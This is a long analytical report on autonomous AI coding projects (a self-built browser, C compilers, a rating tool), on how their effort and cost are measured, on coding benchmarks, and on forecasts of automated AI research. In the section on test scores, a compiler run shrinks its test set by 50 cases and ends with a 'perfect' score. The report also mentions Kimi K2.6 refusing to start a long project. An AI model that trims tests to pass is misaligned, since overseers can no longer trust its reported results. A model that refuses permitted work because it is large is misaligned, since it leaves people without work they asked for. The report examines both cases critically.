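Senko Rašić had been testing new models on small games for about a year and a half and wanted to see how an autonomous agent would handle a large project over time. In early October 2026 he had Claude start writing a web browser called SWB. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes the first seven weeks.

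Rašić tells Claude which pages should work and leaves the rest to it. For example, he wants to read the BBC and Ars Technica, read and post on Hacker News, and use Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and GitHub. He doesn't ask for good scores on standard browser tests. He told Claude not to consult him about technical matters, and when it does anyway, he tells it to do whatever it recommends. Claude chose to write the browser in Rust, a language he can't read.

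He did set some ground rules:

- Claude may not copy code from existing browsers.
- It may not use a finished browser or JavaScript engine, such as Servo or Chrome's V8.
- It may use general-purpose libraries, for example to decode images, but has to write anything specific to browsers itself.
- It has to record the libraries it uses and any source that gave it an idea.

Claude uses Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is based on, as a reference program. It writes a small test, sees how Chromium behaves and makes SWB do the same. On the BBC's page, SWB puts all 2,745 elements within two pixels of where Chromium puts them.

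The project nearly failed in its first few days. Claude had started many subagents, each working on its own feature, but they edited the same files, so Claude spent much of its time resolving conflicts and used up tokens very quickly. Rašić told it to work on one feature at a time with one agent, and to finish, review and test each piece before starting another. Rašić says the project has gone smoothly since then. Claude still delegates parts of a task to subagents so that they don't fill the main agent's context window. Opus 5.5 does the hardest programming, and Claude uses cheaper models for easier work, with Sonnet doing simpler development and Haiku handling chores such as reading command output.

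Rašić was also determined not to spend any extra money. He pays $100 a month for a Claude subscription and rarely reaches its weekly limit, so he uses what is left for SWB. He estimates that the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at Anthropic's per-token prices for developers. By that estimate, a company that pays by the token would spend 35 to 50 times the price of two months of his subscription. The seven weeks are hard to interpret because they include the time when work stopped until the next week's allowance.

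By November 20, SWB had about 400,000 lines of Rust, plus 500,000 lines of tests, 130,000 lines of tools and 60,000 lines of documentation and specifications. The finished program takes up 35 megabytes and runs on Linux. Rašić uses it regularly to read websites. It has its own JavaScript engine and can run many of the scripts that ordinary sites use, but it handles complex web applications poorly because it still lacks many of the functions that browsers provide to JavaScript.

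SWB keeps cookies in memory only until it closes, so Rašić uses it as a private browser for random links. That protects him from some tracking, but opening unfamiliar pages is dangerous in a browser whose code no person has reviewed. He has never looked at the code and doesn't intend to. He had seen no maintenance problems at 400,000 lines, though he was judging only by how the browser behaves on the sites he visits.

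### Mollick's nine-and-a-half-hour run

In June 2026 the researcher Ethan Mollick had a program built with much less human involvement, as he recounts in One Useful Thing's *What it feels like to work with Mythos*. His research often requires people to judge messy material, for example by rating how innovative an idea is, and then a check of whether the raters agree. AI models could do some of the rating, but calibrating them against human raters is difficult and expensive, so Mollick asked Claude Fable 5 to solve this problem.

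The model wrote a 19-page design document, then worked from it for nine and a half hours to build Concord. The program takes in datasets, calibrates the human and AI ratings, and analyses the results. Mollick spent an hour with it. He found some errors and omissions, a few of which came from the design he had requested, and had the model correct them. He expected that a software engineer would still need to remove other bugs.

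AI also did most of the work of preparing the 19-page specification. Mollick compares his role to that of a patron, who describes what he wants, pays for it and judges the result. Rašić is more like a product manager, because he keeps choosing what his browser should do next. Mollick reports no token count or cost. An hour of testing is not enough to establish that a statistical program is correct.

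### Kinds of intervention

Even complete records of human hours would not show what people contributed, so the table separates six kinds of human intervention in three builds. A dash means the developer's account mentions none of that kind.

| Intervention | Anthropic's C compiler | SWB | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Carlini listed the compiler's main features | Rašić named websites and set ground rules | Mollick described the problem, and the model wrote the design |
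| Test building | Carlini found test suites and wrote scripts to run them | Left to Claude, which compares SWB with Chromium | — |
| Changing the process | Carlini gave some agents special jobs and added a faster test option | Rašić limited the work to one feature at a time | — |
| Unblocking | Carlini devised the method that used GCC to find faulty files | — | — |
| Technical decisions | Carlini chose Rust and parts of the architecture | Left to Claude | Left to the model, within the design Mollick had requested |
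| Acceptance | Carlini watched for mistakes and tried the compiler on large programs | Rašić uses the browser | Mollick looked for errors for an hour and had them corrected |

The time an intervention takes is a poor guide to its importance. Rašić could have taken only a minute to type his instruction about working on one feature at a time, but he had thought the project might collapse without such a change. The instruction was not a technical decision about the browser, so his claim to have made none still holds. But describing SWB as completely autonomous without mentioning this instruction would be misleading.

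Reviewing a finished build can also lead a person to add requirements. Before Concord, Mollick had the same model build a map of how long it takes to travel from various cities. He noticed that many remote places, including parts of Greenland, had only rough estimates and told the model to find real travel times. The model then researched details such as how often ships sail to Pitcairn Island. The first version of the map worked and would probably have passed a software test, but Mollick wanted better data than it contained.

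The skill involved also matters, because an hour of expert help is much harder to replace. Few people could have devised Carlini's method for finding errors in a compiled kernel, whereas anyone who reads the news can tell Claude that the BBC's page looks wrong.

### Hours of running and hours of progress

Even the wall-clock time can be hard to determine. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) describes the making of two programs that imitate the Atari 2600 game console, with coding agents writing large parts on their own. The project lasted 29 days but was idle for about 80% of that time, mostly because of travel without reliable internet.

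The researchers estimated active time from the project's 373 commits, counting any gap of more than three hours between commits as a break. If commits came at 9:00, 10:00, 12:30 and 17:00, the first three would form a session of three and a half hours, and the last would start a new session. With a two-hour limit, the first session would end at 10:00 and last an hour. For the whole project, the three-hour limit gives 137 active hours, compared with 106 for a two-hour limit and 162 for a four-hour limit. These figures don't separate human work from agent work.

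Agents can also be active without making progress, as when Carlini's 16 agents all fixed the same Linux bug. Huang and colleagues report that 929 of 1,015 agent sessions on the Genesis compiler contributed commits that remain in the project's history. This figure doesn't show how much work was wasted, because a commit stays in the history even if a later one replaces all of its code. A session that adds a bug and a session that removes it both count as contributions.

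Test scores can rise without progress too. Huang and colleagues also had agents continue work on an older compiler, which had passed 1,558 of 1,870 tests. An audit traced 190 of the failures to a fault in the script that compared the outputs. Correcting the script would raise the pass rate from 83% to 93% with no change to the compiler. In one of the two continuation runs, the test set then shrank by 50 cases, some of which used features the compiler didn't support. The run ended with a perfect score on the remaining 1,820.

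A net score can hide setbacks as well. Genesis agents also built software that draws 3D graphics for web pages. Between two versions, its score on the second WebGL test suite rose by 34, because 39 pages that had failed began to pass and five that had passed began to fail.

### How long people would have taken

Human-equivalent effort is the most quoted entry on the sheet and the least certain. There are three main ways to estimate it.

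#### Expert judgment

An expert can look at the finished program and estimate how long it would take to write. This is quick, but the estimates vary a lot. For example, Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild gotree, the bioinformatics toolkit from MirrorCode.

AI models can make such judgments in bulk. Epoch AI had three models estimate how long each of 7,524 changes to Codex's code would take an unaided person. The models largely agreed on which changes were harder, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which covers machine-learning tasks, the models' estimates sometimes differ by more than a factor of ten. The author's own estimates for three tasks, made before seeing the models', were three to eight times lower. One reason may be that a person with weeks to work can find a shortcut,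 such as labelling the data by hand. Kimi K2.6 refused to start the Atari project because it estimated that the work would take months.

#### Timing people

Timing skilled people on the same task is the most direct method, and METR has used it for many shorter tasks. But most tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that times for longer tasks are more often guessed than measured. The reason is the amount of labor required. If the gotree job takes ten weeks, timing five engineers on it would use almost a full year of paid work.

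#### Formulas based on code size

A formula needs only a line count. The best-known one is basic COCOMO, which the engineer Barry Boehm published in 1981:

effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines)^1.05

The exponent is slightly above 1, so a program twice as long takes slightly more than twice the effort. For the 16,000 lines of gotree, the result is 2.4 × 16^1.05, or about 44 person-months. That is roughly 190 weeks of work, 11 to 95 times Epoch AI's estimate.

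Much of the gap probably arises because the two estimates are for different jobs. *Measuring Woody*, which applies the formula to the Debian 3.0 operating system, cautions that it assumes traditional commercial development and gives at best an order of magnitude. A companion formula estimates the schedule as 2.5 × effort^0.38, which for gotree is about ten and a half months, so COCOMO describes a team of about four people developing a new product over that time. Epoch AI's engineer is rebuilding a finished program. Epoch AI points out that this program, its documentation and the example tests serve as a precise specification, so the engineer never has to decide what the 40 commands should do. Programming tools have also improved since 1981. Nobody has timed an engineer on gotree, so it's unclear how much of the gap each difference explains, or whether Epoch AI's range is right.

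The formula also gives higher estimates for wordier code. COCOMO puts the 64,305-line SQLite from Cursor's old swarm at 190 person-months and the new swarm's 9,908-line version at 27, a sevenfold difference for the same result. While building the Genesis compiler, one agent accidentally committed a 74,107-line file that the compiler had generated, and its manager removed the file three seconds later. COCOMO would count a program of that length as about 220 person-months of work.

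The formula's estimate also depends on which lines are counted. SWB's 400,000 lines of browser code correspond to about 108 person-years, or about 253 if the 500,000 lines of tests are included.

#### Effort is not time saved

Even an accurate estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI is only an upper limit on the time AI saved. Epoch AI found that 8% of the Codex engineers' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced changes that would have taken at least 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. But it warns that without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different. The same applies to whole products. Mollick says researchers had needed something like Concord for years, but it had never been profitable to make. Rašić is unlikely to have paid for a century of programming to get a second browser for reading the news.

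### Why cost per line misleads

Anthropic's compiler cost about 20 cents per line. SWB would have cost roughly 2 cents per line at per-token prices, or 1 cent if the tests count as lines. The Genesis compiler cost about a fiftieth of a cent per line. The thousandfold difference between the two C compilers reflects the price of the models and how much code each build used for the job far more than it reflects how well the agents worked.

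Cost per line also makes bloated code look better than compact code. If each of Cursor's SQLite builds had cost $1,000, the bloated version would have cost 1.6 cents per line and the compact one 10 cents. Deleting code looks even worse by this measure because it adds to the cost and reduces the number of lines, as when Stenström's agent removed 333 lines from his HTML parser and made it faster.

It makes more sense to compare what different builds spend to reach the same result. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both rebuilt gotree in several programming languages, for $100 to $400 per rebuild. The runs had the same reference program and tests and no human help, so the fourfold range comes from the models, the languages and chance.

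## Whether the results carry over to ordinary software engineering

Few programmers are ever asked to rebuild a finished program such as gotree. Most work on software that people already use, for managers or customers who have only partly decided what they want. Their employers need to know how far the results of the large builds apply to that work.

### How the large builds differ from everyday work

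The last column of the table shows whether each difference makes agents look more or less capable than they would be in an ordinary job.

| | Large autonomous builds | Ordinary engineering | Agents look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Often a published standard that stays the same | Incomplete, and it changes as people try the product | More capable |
| Checking | Often a test suite or reference program from the start | Someone has to decide what counts as correct | More capable |
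| Users and old data | None | People rely on current behaviour, and old records have to survive | More capable |
| Other teams | None | Other people own and change connected systems | More capable |
| Failed attempts | The developer can throw the program away | A bad release can lose data or money | More capable |
| Operation | Nobody is on call | Someone has to repair failures at night | More capable |
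| Libraries | Often forbidden | Programmers use whatever saves work | Less capable |
| Help | Little or none during the run | An agent can ask a colleague | Less capable |
| Size of the job | A whole program | Usually a small change | Less capable |

Old data causes problems that don't arise in a demonstration. Suppose an online shop stores each address as one line of text and wants separate fields for street, town and postcode. In a new program, an agent only has to define three fields. In the shop's program, two million old addresses must also be converted while customers keep ordering, and some lack a postcode or have the flat number in an odd place. If the conversion drops the flat numbers, going back to the old code won't restore them. Malis could abandon three Rust versions of PostgreSQL because nobody kept data in them.

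Live systems also give slower feedback than tests. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, points out that tests give results within seconds or minutes, while reverted changes, incident reports and customer complaints take days or weeks. Often nobody can tell which change caused a complaint. An agent running overnight can respond to dozens of test failures, but the run will end before customers complain about its changes.

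Some rules made the builds harder than a normal job. Rašić's agent had to write its own JavaScript engine, whereas an employee would use an existing one.

### The case against transfer and the case for it

The case against is that ordinary engineering consists largely of steps that the builds leave out. If a manager asks for a list of active customers, the programmer has to find out whether "active" means people who logged in this month or people who are paying. Getting that answer may take a week, even if the query takes only ten minutes to write. If writing code from a clear description takes up 30% of a project, an agent that did it instantly would shorten the project by only 30%. Gorinova and colleagues say practitioners consistently name the quality of specifications as the main bottleneck, ahead of the models' ability.

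The results may carry over to ordinary software engineering because people can write specifications and tests where none exist, and agents can do much of that writing, as one did for Mollick's Concord. A company that wants to replace an old system can use that system as the reference program. The same models also keep improving at both building and maintaining software, so progress on one may predict progress on the other.

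Both parts of that argument can be tested. If the missing specification is the main obstacle, agents should do well on ordinary tasks once they have one. If building and maintaining software take the same skill, the models that are best at building should also be best at maintaining.

### Getting the requirements from a customer

In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could find out what a customer wants. For each of 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages, they produced a detailed requirements document, averaging about 6,800 tokens, and then cut it down to a vague request of about 280 tokens. For example, a request for a program that reads certain files might not list all the formats or explain what to do with a damaged file.

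The agent starts without any of the project's code and can ask a simulated customer up to 16 questions. The customer is another language model that can give only prepared answers, covering at most three points at a time. Hidden tests then check the finished program.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most tests (38.2%), followed by GPT-5.5 (37.2%). No model got more than 13 of the 480 programs completely right. All six models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

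The agents' questions were not the main weakness. GPT-5.5 uncovered 74% of the hidden requirements and Opus 4.8 uncovered 70%, yet Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of the tests with 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. Even the complete document gave the best result for only four of the six models.

Putting ready-to-run example tests in GLM-5.1's folder made a much larger difference, raising its score on the smaller projects from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could already have obtained the same examples by asking, so the gain came from being able to run them immediately. This supports the idea that the results carry over to ordinary software engineering, since a team that turns its requirements into tests gives its agent much of what the agents in the big builds had. But the researchers tried this with only one model.

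Real customers are harder to deal with than ICAE-Bench's simulated customer, which always has the answer and never changes its requirements. The benchmark also leaves out existing code, users and data.

### Changing a large existing system

LoLBench starts with the existing code. Large open-source projects often explain a major change and the reasons for it in an enhancement proposal before anyone writes the code. One such proposal, to replace Python's parser, describes the new parser, but programmers still had to work out how to connect it to the rest of Python without breaking anything.

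*Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 completed proposals from 29 systems, including Python, Java and Kubernetes. The systems average 2.4 million lines of code, and the proposals average about 5,000 words. The developers' own solutions changed an average of 65 files. An agent gets the proposal and the code from before the change, and has up to six hours to implement the proposal without internet access.

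The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed 14 of the 100 tasks. In Claude Code, each task took just under an hour and cost $15 on average, and the model passed 53% of the tests for new behaviour. Only 73% of the tests for existing behaviour still passed. Much of that damage could come from a few versions that no longer compiled, but a company could not release those either.

Agents often failed because they didn't find all the code that needed to change. Depending on the model and harness, they opened 46% to 86% of the existing files that the developers had changed, and nearly all the agents edited only 37% to 65% of those files. Typically, an agent changed some of the right modules and missed others. This is less of a problem in a new program, where the agent decides how to organize the code.

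The researchers then gave three agents a list of files and a description of the functions to write, both taken from the developers' solution.

| Model and harness | Proposal only | With files and functions listed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 14% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 3% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, OpenCode | 1% | 17% |

A detailed specification therefore removes much of the difficulty, as expected if the results carry over. But the best agent still failed two-thirds of the tasks. The extra material also came from a finished solution, and someone who could write it in advance would already have done much of the design work.

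The 14% could underestimate or overestimate what agents can do. The agents used only a fraction of their six hours, so they may have stopped too early. On the other hand, the models may have seen some of the developers' public solutions in training.

### Code that a maintainer would accept

A change that passes every test may still not be good enough to keep. Programmers usually submit their work as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that the project's maintainers can accept, reject or send back. METR (2026) asked maintainers to judge agents' solutions to tasks from SWE-bench, an older benchmark based on real bug reports. The maintainers also judged 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the agents' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below their automatic test score, and was rising 9.6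 points a year more slowly.

Gorinova and colleagues cite data on 456,000 pull requests that agents submitted to real projects. Acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%, which is hard to judge without the rate for human pull requests to the same projects.

#### Senior SWE-Bench

Two newer benchmarks build such judgments into the score. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, mostly based on changes by programmers who had made at least 100 commits to the project. The instructions read like messages from a colleague. One message describes a database whose backlog keeps growing for hours until someone restarts the service, although everything else seems to work. The agent has to find the cause and fix it.

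A solution counts as correct if it passes the tests. For new features, another agent adapts some tests to each solution so that different but valid designs can pass. To count as "tasteful", a solution must also meet the task's quality criteria, avoid needless code, follow the project's conventions and compare reasonably well with an expert's version. Two language models judge the last two criteria, and any score above 2 out of 5 passes.

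Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, with 61.8% of its solutions correct and 39.3% both correct and tasteful, compared with 60% and 36.8% for GPT-6 Astra. With about 100 runs per model, this gap could easily be due to chance. More than a third of each model's correct solutions failed the quality checks.

#### FrontierCode

FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). They separated faults that would block a merge from lesser ones. A solution with a blocking fault scores zero, and any other gets points for the criteria it meets.

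In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a single new function. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical today, but if someone later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line of each will go there. The maintainer counted this as a blocking fault.

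Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger changes and puts more weight on requirements that a good programmer would infer. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores are not acceptance rates. If acceptable solutions, meaning those without a blocking fault, earned 85% of the points on average, a score of 45.5% would mean that about 54% of solutions were acceptable.

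Version 2.0 also separated models that had scored similarly on version 1.1. Eight models were within 11 points of one another on version 1.1 but spread over 28 points on version 2.0. The top two lost 9 to 11 points, and the others lost 19 to 27. The tasks and the grading changed together, so the results don't show how much of this was due to unstated requirements. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent models from being trained on them, so outsiders can't check.

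### Whether good builders are good maintainers

Three models took part in both Senior SWE-Bench and the original MirrorCode evaluation.

| Model | MirrorCode, programs rebuilt | Senior SWE-Bench, correct | Senior SWE-Bench, correct and tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 46.8% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 9.5% | 2.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rebuilt more than half as many programs as Opus 4.7 but solved only a fifth as many maintenance tasks. GPT-5.5 did worse than Opus 4.7 on the rebuilds but better on maintenance. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, and the benchmarks differ in harness and settings. Still, a model's score on rebuilding programs is not a reliable substitute for testing it on existing code.

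The trend over time supports transfer more strongly. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5, the share of correct solutions on Senior SWE-Bench rose from 46.8% to 61.8%, and the share of tasteful ones more than doubled. Both models' figures come from the same leaderboard. Comparing them with launch results would be less fair, because Snorkel AI originally gave Claude Fable 5 a tasteful rate of 29.1% and now lists it at 34.7%, so the tasks, grading or settings must have changed. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also lead both FrontierCode 2.0 and the program-building benchmark Zero2Repo. However, scores on SlopCodeBench have barely moved since GPT-5.5.

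### A product built under human direction

OpenAI used agents to build a million-line internal product with real users. Three engineers started with an empty repository in late August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. In five months they merged about 1,500 pull requests, all written by Codex. Lopopolo reports an average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per working day, which implies about 430 engineer-days, or nearly two years of work for one person. OpenAI estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

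The engineers spent their time deciding what to build next, breaking large goals into smaller ones, writing prompts and checking results. They also turned users' feedback into conditions that a finished feature had to meet. When Codex failed, they worked out which tool or piece of information it lacked and had Codex add it. Progress was slow at first because much of this was missing.

As Codex wrote more code, the engineers could no longer test everything, so they let it start a separate copy of the application for each change, operate it through a browser and read its logs. Codex could then check for itself whether it had followed an instruction such as making the service start in under 800 milliseconds. The team also moved decisions from chat threads and shared documents into the repository, because Codex could not see them anywhere else.

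In effect, the engineers gave an ordinary product some of the advantages of a showcase build by providing written requirements and checks that an agent can run. By February 2026, Codex could take a bug report, reproduce the fault, record a video of it, fix it, record another video, respond to reviews and merge the change. It asked a person only when a decision required judgment. Lopopolo warns against assuming that this would work elsewhere without a similar investment.

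The case is encouraging for skilled teams building new products, but it offers less evidence about older software. The repository contained no older human-written code, and the engineers could arrange everything to suit the agent. The product was an internal test version with some outside testers, and Lopopolo doesn't say what it does.

### Where the builds are a good guide

The build results carry over best to rewrites, ports to another programming language, and standard components such as parsers and file converters. For these jobs, the old program or a published standard provides the specification and many of the tests. Anthropic relays a report from the payments company Stripe that Claude Fable 5 made a change across 50 million lines of Ruby code in one day, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Anthropic also says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its own engineers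 with "otherwise-infeasible software migrations". Anthropic sells these models, and it gives no count of failures for either claim. On Senior SWE-Bench, the only public task labelled as a migration had a tasteful solve rate of 78%, while 32 of the 50 public tasks had a rate of zero. If a rewritten system holds valuable data, putting it into service is still a separate job.

The builds are a partial guide to adding features to a well-tested product or writing a new tool for a small group of users. They show that agents can write the code once someone has settled the details and provided a way to check that the code matches them. A realistic estimate of the time needed has to include the hours people spend on that preparation and on reviewing the result. The best agents now produce an acceptable change on roughly four in ten of Senior SWE-Bench's tasks without any feedback. That rate is too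 low for unattended work, but it is useful to a programmer who can send unacceptable changes back to the agent.

The builds are a poor guide to work where the hard part is deciding what to make, getting several teams to agree, converting irreplaceable data or repairing a service during an outage. None of the four benchmarks covers such work, though ICAE-Bench comes closest with its simulated customer. All four stop grading once the agent submits its code. A company could learn more by tracking agents' changes for several months after release and counting how many it had to undo, how many caused outages and how many hours its engineers spent on the changes.

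## What the builds imply for forecasts of automated engineering and research

AI research involves a lot of programming, so agents that can build large programs might speed up the development of better agents. The argument from the builds to faster AI progress has four steps, and each needs an assumption.

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Agents finish builds that would take people weeks. | The accounts are accurate, and people did little of the hard work themselves. |
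| They can therefore do most software engineering. | Most engineering can have goals and checks as clear as those in the builds. |
| They therefore speed up AI research. | Research is held up mainly by engineering, and not by ideas or computing power. |
| AI progress therefore keeps accelerating. | Each improvement adds more research capacity than the next improvement requires. |

The assumption about ordinary engineering holds only in part, as the Senior SWE-Bench results show. Simple arithmetic shows what the last two assumptions involve.

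If programming takes up 40% of the time in a research project, even instant programming would make research only 1.7 times as fast. For a larger gain, agents would also have to choose better experiments or shorten the wait for results.

If each generation of models makes a lab 20% faster but takes 10% more work than the one before, new generations arrive at shorter and shorter intervals. If each takes 30% more work instead, the intervals grow, even though AI does more and more of the research.

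### METR's time horizons

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. A task's length is the time skilled people need to complete it, not the time the model runs. METR estimates the horizon by timing people on a set of tasks and giving the same tasks to the model.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's mostly software-related tasks now double about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase per year. METR (2026) earlier found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025, slightly more than a threefold increase per year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. If the trend continued, they would reach a full working month around September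 2027.

The growth rate is better established than the horizons themselves. In January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

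Increasing the length of tasks AI can complete by a given factor is harder from some starting points than from others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to work out how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

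AI models look less capable on tasks without checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a trial in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find improvement on hard-to-score tasks, and on METR's coding and optimization tasks models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training, and warned that progress in other abilities may not have sped up as much.

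### How a one-day horizon can produce weeks of work

Anthropic built its C compiler with Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra). Regehr thought many programmers could not have written the compiler in six months. These can both be true because the agents could split up the work, test each part and try again.

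Suppose a project would take a person 400 hours, or ten weeks, and a model with a 27-hour horizon has a constant risk of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its chance of finishing the project without such a mistake is 2^(−400/27), about one in 29,000.

Dividing the project into 400 one-hour pieces does not help by itself. The model gets each piece right 97.5% of the time, but all 400 have to be right, so the chance of a correct program is still one in 29,000. If a test detects every faulty piece and the model can try each piece up to three times, that chance rises to 99%, and the retries add less than 3% to the work.

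If the test misses one fault in ten, the chance drops to 35%. The calculation also assumes that correct pieces fit together, but in Malis's third attempt at PostgreSQL they did not. A successful ten-week build is therefore as much evidence of good tests as of a capable model, and it does not show that the model has a ten-week horizon.

The same approach is harder to use in research. A compiler test takes seconds, but testing a new training method may take days on expensive chips, so making three attempts at every piece would cost far more. The tests would also be less reliable, because a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one.

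### The AI Futures Project's November forecast

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over its own development. In November 2026 the group sharply shortened its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo had the shortest forecast in the group, and he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

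The biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.7 times its historical level, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. Under Kokotajlo's earlier model, the chance of an effect this large by November was less than 4%.

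The group then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways.

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold figure | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gain per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
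| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because they draw heavily on Anthropic's recent progress and on AI companies' reports about themselves. In the data on Anthropic's tasks, for example, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad request under human supervision, and Claude provided some of the ratings (The Rundown AI).

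Outsiders also can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was not surprised by the estimate, but notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

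The group's record gives some reason for caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75%. If METR is right about Anthropic, progress has since sped up greatly. The forecast could still be too early if the acceleration is temporary or limited to tasks that are easy to score.

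#### What role the builds played

None of the methods in the table uses a completed compiler, browser or other large program as an input. The builds have had more influence on how people describe current AI than on published forecast dates. When METR, Epoch AI's partner on MirrorCode, announced the early results in April, it called them "evidence that AI can already do some weeks-long coding tasks" but gave no forecast.

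Opus 4.6, the model behind the C compiler, did change one forecast. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerns the "automated coder", AI that a leading company would find harder to give up than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo had thought this would require a model that succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people three years. After Opus 4.6, he lowered the requirement to one-year tasks. With the length of tasks that models can complete doubling every 3.6 months, that change brings the milestone forward by about six months. He was responding to the model in general, so the compiler explains at most part of the change.

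Cotra also changed her mind because of Opus 4.6, but she relied on METR's measurements. In January she had expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only weeks later, she called her forecast much too conservative. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to her original guess, but the new tasks are harder, so the two numbers are not directly comparable.

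By August the AI Futures Project had become less confident in using time horizons at all. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say it is unclear what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up a company's own engineers. A showcase build doesn't measure that speedup, because it doesn't show what the engineers would otherwise have done.

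### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on the tasks its researchers actually give to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from November, estimates how often agents finish them without anyone stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these results:

| Task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
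| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Extending the line between the two October figures puts the 50% success point at roughly two hours, far below the 27 hours in METR's tests. Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls the second group complex inference coding.

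The 25% figure is surprising if agents mainly need something to test against, because this kind of code can often be checked by comparing its output with that of a slower version. But the code also has to be fast and fit into a large existing system. Agents did poorly on LoLBench for similar reasons, often missing files that needed to change.

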